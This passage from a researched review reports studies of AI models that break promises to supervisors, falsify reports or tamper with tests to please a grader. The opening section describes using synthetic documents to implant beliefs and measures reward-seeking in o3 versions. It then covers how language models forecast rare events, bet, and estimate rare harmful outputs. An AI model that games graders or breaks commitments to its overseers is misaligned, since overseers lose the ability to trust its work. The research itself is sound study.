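The team therefore implanted the beliefs through synthetic document finetuning. In this method, researchers have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that present a false claim as true. They then train the model under study to predict this text. According to Højmark and colleagues, Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that claims implanted this way behave much like real knowledge, in that models apply them to indirectly related tasks and maintain them under hostile questioning.

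A belief about the grader alone would not show whom a model is trying to please. If it learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like it too. Each set of documents therefore describes two authorities with opposite preferences. In one version, the grader rewards compact one-line lists while users prefer longer loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

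(rate of the style when the grader wants it) − (rate when the other authority wants it)

and it is positive if the model sides with the grader. For the style experiments, each authority's preference took about 4,600 documents, so each model trained on roughly 9,200, or 20 million tokens (word fragments). The documents described only what each authority wanted and never how an AI had responded, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

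To check the method, the team trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority. For example, when the grader and users wanted different things on short programming tasks, the gap for the copy trained to please the grader was 81 percentage points. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, and the original model had already favoured the grader.

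They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped them. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its work. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

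| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version sometimes described the conflict in its reasoning. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, decided that the grader would only run the unit tests, and broke its promise. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, where the model could finish only by falsifying reports.

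Training a model to cheat made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. On short tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

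The trend over training comes from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The models could usually state an implanted fact when asked, but they did not always use it while working, so a small gap might mean only that the model did not use the belief. The team had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had altered its beliefs, although these models showed no clear sign of doubt.

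Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes implanting a belief called "Simulation Theology" in AI systems as a safeguard. He bases the idea on evidence that people with psychopathic traits commit fewer antisocial acts if they believe that someone is always watching and that punishment is certain. The results with o3 suggest that training could make a model act on such a belief, at least in short tasks. They also suggest that the safeguard would be weak against anyone who could add to the training data. If an AI behaved well only because it expected simulators to punish it, documents that taught it the opposite could make it stop behaving well.

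## How language models estimate unlikely events and bet on them

When a language model controls an agent whose objective depends on a rare event, the model has to estimate that event's probability. Nobody has tested whether models can recognise a chance of 1 in a billion, because checking the answer would take billions of trials. Researchers have tested them on chances down to about 1 in 1,000, and have offered them gambles with about a 1 in 500,000 chance of winning the largest prize.

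### Replaying the future a thousand times

A single real outcome reveals little about whether a forecast of 1% was right. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by asking models about simulated worlds. In one of their simulators, Micropolis, the open-source version of the game SimCity, they let 15 cities run without a player and paused each one after 20 and again after 30 game years. They gave 24 models a written report on each paused city and asked how likely various events were over the next three to ten game years. To find the right answers, they ran each city forward from the pause 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a plane crashed in 15 of those runs, the probability of a crash was 1.5%.

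The questions included 940 about rare events, which happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but every model overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. The more capable models overestimated less. Results were similar in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. The average probability of 300 rare events in the game was about 2%, and the models' average forecasts were between 13% and 34%. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable.

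Errors of this size would matter to an agent that uses a cut-off. Given an accurate estimate, a guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 2% would allow an action with a true risk of 1.5%, but it would block that action if it relied on any of these models' typical estimates.

The bias is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the benchmark includes only events whose chance in the replays was 5% or less. The replays started from the complete state of the city, while the models saw only a report. Suppose a report leaves it equally likely that the true chance of a fire is 1% or 9%. The best possible forecast is then 5%, but if the benchmark keeps only the cases at 1%, that forecast looks five times too high. No model beat a rule of always answering 5%, but this also means little, because the rule relies on knowing that no event in the set is above 5%.

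A comparison with base rates is fairer. Lee and colleagues used the same event's frequency in the other cities as a forecast, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. In FreeCiv, only nine did. Those nine gave the lowest forecasts overall, which made them do worse on questions about more likely events, so they may not have been better at telling which events were rare.

The test conditions may also have affected the size of the error. The researchers set most models to their lowest reasoning level and put up to 50 questions in one prompt, and they found that the bias depended on such details.

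The test also cannot show how models handle much smaller probabilities. An event with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 replays. If it happens once, the benchmark records its probability as 1 in 1,000. The researchers left another 826 Micropolis questions out of the rare-event set because the events never happened in the replays.

They also used FreeCiv to test how models respond to new evidence. After a model had made a forecast, they revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, for instance that a civilisation had lost three cities. When the fact mattered noticeably, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was often wrong, and only 7 of the 24 models became more accurate on average.

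### Scores that barely register rare events

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, measured in bits. Lower is better on both. Both are proper scoring rules, like the one that rewards a counterfactual oracle, but they differ greatly in how heavily they penalize a mistake about a rare event.

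| | Brier score for a forecast of 1 in 1,000 | Brier score for 1 in 100,000 | Log score for 1 in 1,000 | Log score for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.998 | 0.99998 | 9.97 bits | 16.61 bits |
| It does not happen | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0014 bits | 0.000014 bits |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives it 1 in 100,000. If the event happens, the second forecaster does worse than the first by only 0.002 on the Brier score, but by 6.6 bits on the log score.

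The difference between the log score and the Brier score remains over many questions. Suppose 10,000 events each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and ten of them happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 1 in 100,000 chance finishes behind an accurate forecaster by 52 bits on the log score and by a total of 0.0098 on the Brier score. A forecaster who says 60% on a single coin toss, where the true chance is 50%, can expect to lose 0.01 on the Brier score, which is slightly more than the total penalty for the hundredfold error on all 10,000 rare events.

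A benchmark that averages Brier scores over all its questions can therefore rank models correctly on ordinary events while barely measuring their accuracy on rare ones. Lee and colleagues note that any forecast between 0 and 5% on their rare events scores at most 0.0025 worse than the correct probability. They use the log score for these questions instead, but they first raise every forecast below 1 in 1,000 to that level so that a forecast of zero can't receive an infinite penalty. As a result, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 get the same score.

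Scoring only the cases in which a dramatic event happened would be worse, because the best strategy would be to forecast every disaster with certainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this by choosing questions based on the event's probability, before drawing any outcome.

### When the size of the outcome counts

Yes-or-no questions also hide errors about how extreme an outcome might be. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast five percentiles of each quantity. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is nine tenths of the gap between forecast and outcome if the outcome is higher, and one tenth if it is lower. Suppose 500 people catch a disease. A model that put its 90th percentile at 2,000 loses 150 points, and one that put it at 2 million loses 199,950. On the yes-or-no question of whether more than 1,000 people would fall ill, neither model could have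 lost more than 1 point under the Brier score.

With these penalties, more capable models sometimes did worse. The researchers compared 28 models on FreeCiv games. The rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance was +0.67 for the nearest turns and −0.42 for the most distant. On yes-or-no questions about the games, it was +0.45. The worse results came from the 90th-percentile forecasts, in which more capable models extended growth further into the future, while their 10th percentiles hardly changed.

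To find the cause, the team generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention made them fall. They gave the models the growth phase as a list of unlabelled numbers and had them forecast the rest. The correlation was −0.62, compared with +0.61 for series that rose in a straight line before a similar fall. The effect therefore seems to come from accelerating growth combined with a possible reversal. It also appeared in records of Covid cases, American house prices and hyperinflation, but not influenza.

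Models can make this mistake even with crises they can identify. When asked directly about the hyperinflations, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast late-1980s Brazilian prices, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, then continued "But following the trend..." and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

*ForecastBench-Sim*, by largely the same team, reported the opposite error. In its FreeCiv games, more capable models forecast quantities better at every distance, but upper percentiles tended to be too low. At 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with at most 25% for a well-calibrated forecaster. For American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks ahead. Yet Merrill and colleagues had found that more capable models made worse 20-week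 forecasts for those same measles seasons, with a correlation of −0.41.

The two measles results can both be true. A model might set its upper percentiles slightly too low in most seasons and far too high in a few. Counting how often outcomes exceed the forecast would then show underestimation, while the average penalty would depend mainly on the few large overestimates. The reversal in FreeCiv is harder to explain. *ForecastBench-Sim* used newer models, a different set of questions and 1,000 replays of each game, and any of these could be the cause.

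An occasional huge overestimate is the more dangerous error for an agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes. Even with accurate probabilities, such an agent would bet far too much on a prize it estimated to be millions of times larger than any it could win.

### Betting against a model's own numbers

Probabilities can contradict one another even when nobody knows the right answer. If a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, a bettor can sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome for $1.10 in total and pay out exactly $1. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such bets exist exactly when a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability.

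In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this theorem to measure how far models contradict themselves. They gave each model a stock's daily returns over the past 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events. Each model answered each question in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers.

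The researchers then looked for the most profitable bets against those answers. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, and let b_i be the amount staked on it, with a negative amount for a bet against it. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes to

maximise t, subject to

Σ b_i × (M_ij − p_i) ≥ t for every range j

Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

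The first condition guarantees a profit of at least t, whatever the return is. The second limits the total stake to one unit. Maximizing t under these conditions is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve exactly. If the largest possible t is zero, the model's probabilities are consistent.

In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave a 40% chance to the smaller fall, 38.33% to the smaller rise, and 81.67% to the event that one of the two would happen, which should have been 78.33%. Suppose a bettor stakes a third of a dollar on each of the first two events and a third of a dollar against the combined one. The payouts always cancel. The bettor receives 81.67 ÷ 3 = 27.22 cents and pays (40 + 38.33) ÷ 3 = 26.11 cents, which leaves a certain profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The size of the repair matches this profit. Moving each of the three probabilities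 by 1.1 percentage points would make them consistent, and at least one of them has to move that far.

Over 100 combinations of stock and day, the guaranteed profit against the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar, of which rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent of the 15 models tested. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent, with a guaranteed profit of about 20 cents per dollar. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so models that look about equally accurate can differ greatly in how exploitable they are.

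Irrelevant remarks made the contradictions worse. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes significantly raised the guaranteed profit, in some cases by an order of magnitude. A tenfold rise would bring the original average to about 2 cents per dollar. In the most damaging notes, the person reported feeling optimistic about the stock or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even remarks about having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70% had an effect.

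Suppose a model would give 50% to an event and 50% to its opposite, but a stray mention of 70% raises each answer to 52%. The two answers add up to 104%, so a bettor who stakes half a unit against each makes a certain profit of 2 cents per dollar. The bettor doesn't need to know anything about the event, only that the remark will raise both answers.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the inconsistency, and averaging several attempts helped only a little. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency, presumably because the model could then compare its answers. In ordinary use, related questions usually come from different people at different times, so they can't be combined into one prompt.

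The method doesn't need outcomes, so it can test forecasts years before anyone can score them. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. The method cannot show whether consistent answers are accurate, since a model that assigned 100% probability to every stock rising by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent.

Small probabilities also contribute very little to the measure. Suppose a model gives a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a nuclear accident somewhere in Europe and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one in France. An accident in France is also an accident in Europe, so it can't be more likely, but the model rates it 100 times as likely. A bettor can exploit this contradiction for a guaranteed profit of only about 0.005 cents per dollar staked, no more than rounding might produce in the stock experiment. The bettor can make a large profit only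 by choosing the stakes. With a trillion dollars staked, the guaranteed profit is about $50 million.

### Paying more for a game that is worth less

Stating a probability is different from acting on it. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how much its answers vary.

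Most models made modest offers, as people do. Of the 28 models, 25 named a finite amount at a temperature of 0, and the median was $20. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 named a finite amount, and the median was $10.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses. A player who got no heads in 20 tosses would receive 2²⁰ dollars, about $1 million. Each toss adds $1 to the expected payoff, and the payout for getting no heads adds another $1, so the shortened game is worth $21 on average. Most models offered exactly $21. Huang and colleagues classed 25 models at the lower temperature and 26 at the higher one as following the mathematics, a category that also includes a few infinite or impossible bids.

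The shortened game pays the same as the original if heads appears within 20 tosses and at most half as much otherwise, so nobody should offer more for it than for the original. But at the higher temperature, at least half of the models with finite bids offered $10 or less for the original, and 26 of the 28 models were in the category that mostly bid $21 for the shortened game. At least 11 models must therefore have been in both groups, and nearly all of those would have offered more for the shortened game.

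This rules out some natural explanations for the models' caution. An agent that ignored every chance below 1 in 1,000 would stop counting at around the tenth toss and offer about $10 for either game. An agent with bounded utility might make a low offer for the original game, but it would never offer more for a version with some of the prizes removed. In the $21 bid, the top prize of 2²⁰ dollars also gets full weight, though a player has only a 1 in 524,288 chance of winning it. It seems more likely that the models calculate the expected value when it is finite and otherwise name an amount that sounds reasonable.

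Asking the models to work out the expected payoff first did not make them consistent. Of the 28 models, 23 still made a finite offer for the original game, while 25 followed the mathematics in the shortened one. Telling them to imagine being human made more of their responses to changes in the game resemble people's, but about two thirds of the responses stayed in the same category as before.

Other changes to the game produced more extreme bids. The researchers gave each model an imaginary $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, so it could afford at most $100 per play. About half of the models offered the full $100. Someone could therefore get a cautious-looking model to spend everything by restating the offer, without faking evidence or promising a larger prize.

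The experiment is limited because it used imaginary money, tested most models with their reasoning mode turned off, and included none newer than April 2026. The St Petersburg game is also famous, so models that bid low may just be repeating what they have read about how people play it. The researchers took their standard for human behaviour from earlier studies instead of asking people the same questions.

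### One chance in a thousand of $5,000

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. The theory claims that people give small probabilities too much weight. Given a choice between $5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000, most people take the gamble. But most would rather lose $5 for certain than accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. This explains why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

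Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put both choices to several models 100 times each. None of the four main models gave the human combination of answers. The answers that the researchers classed as rational made up 92% of GPT-4's responses, 28% of Llama 3 70B's, and none of Claude 3 Opus's or Gemini 1.5 Pro's. If "rational" here means choosing the safe option both times, as it does in another of the study's questions, every other response accepted the risk of losing $5,000, which amounts to turning down fair insurance against a rare disaster.

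These models date from 2023 and 2024. Telling them to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to three questions about prospect theory by about 4 percentage points, but then adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human error lowered it by 29 points.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, looked for the same tendency with a formula. They had seven models choose between lotteries in 35 pairs, 256 times for each pair, and fitted the weight that each model seemed to give a probability p:

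w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, small chances count for more than they should, and above 1, they count for less. The formula did not describe two of the models well. For the other five, the results can be converted into the weight that each would give a chance of 1 in 1,000:

| | γ | Weight given to a chance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
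| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 1 in 56 |
| People, in an earlier study | 0.685 | 1 in 115 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 1 in 280 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.867 | 1 in 400 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | 1 in 460 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.645 | 1 in 86 billion |

If these curves held for small probabilities, Mistral 7B would pay about 18 times too much for a chance at a very unlikely prize, and Qwen2.5 7B would give that chance almost no weight. That is a large assumption, because the lotteries came from a study of Vietnamese villagers and included no probability below one in ten. The last column therefore extrapolates each curve far beyond the data. The data support the direction of each model's error better than its size, and even the direction differs between models.

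Wang and colleagues also replaced the numbers with phrases such as "highly unlikely", matching each phrase to the probability that each model associated with it. The fitted values of γ changed considerably, which suggests that a model may act differently on the same odds when they are stated in words. Words are also too coarse for rare events, since people understand the least likely of the study's 14 phrases to mean about 10%.

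The studies therefore disagree about whether models overweight small chances, underweight them or calculate with them correctly. This may be partly because the researchers elicited choices differently. Wang and colleagues turned reasoning off in some models and told the others not to calculate expected values, while the shortened St Petersburg game lends itself to that calculation. The wording of a problem also affects the choices. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, asked five models to choose tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. The options had the same expected benefit in points. The models chose the riskiest tactic about 1% of the time when the scores were level and 86% of the time when their team was behind. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models similar choices as plain mathematics. This experiment shows how much the story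 around a gamble can affect choices, but it doesn't show how models treat very small chances, because the lowest probability in the championship problem was 25%.

### How often a model will do something rare

Developers use models to estimate small probabilities, but they also have to estimate how likely the models themselves are to do something rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in 10 million. If it handles a billion requests a day, it will give dangerous instructions about 100 times a day, but a tester who checks 100,000 responses has a 99% chance of finding none.

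A test that finds no failures puts only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. If n random samples contain no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n. With 100,000 samples, that limit is 3 in 100,000. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion samples, each of which would have to be checked.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs with fewer samples. They estimated how often random inputs would lead a small language model to produce one particular token, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Both approaches they compared did better than simple random sampling.

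Importance sampling, the more accurate of the two, searches for inputs that cause the rare output, tests them more often than they would naturally occur, and then adjusts the estimate for their higher frequency. Suppose one request in a million contains a certain phrase, and the phrase produces the bad output 10% of the time. The true rate is then one in 10 million. A tester who puts the phrase in half of 1,000 test requests will see about 50 failures, a rate of 0.05. The phrase is 500,000 times more common in the test than in real use, so the tester divides 0.05 by 500,000 and gets an estimate of one in 10 million, which matches the true rate. But the method depends on finding the right inputs. If the search missed another phrase that causes ten times as many failures, the estimate will be 11 times too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

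The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how often a model would produce a rare output without having to observe that output. Before a model chooses a token, it calculates a score for every candidate. The tester records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score across many inputs, fits a curve to these gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the target would score highest. Small errors in the curve lead to large errors in its tail. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the target scores highest only when the gap is at least five standard deviations smaller than average, this happens about 3 times in 10 million. A tester who underestimates the standard deviation by 9% will place the same point at five and a half standard deviations and estimate 2 in 100 million, which is about 15 times too low.

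In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolated from a set of test requests. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added more requests, and they used this pattern to predict what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many. Such forecasts are useful to a developer moving from a trial to a public release, but they assume that the later requests resemble the ones in the trial.

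Even an estimate that was exactly right can become wrong when the requests change. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a billion across ordinary requests, but one strange wording produces it 10% of the time. If someone publishes that wording and one request in 10,000 begins to use it, the rate rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original rate, even though the model has not changed.
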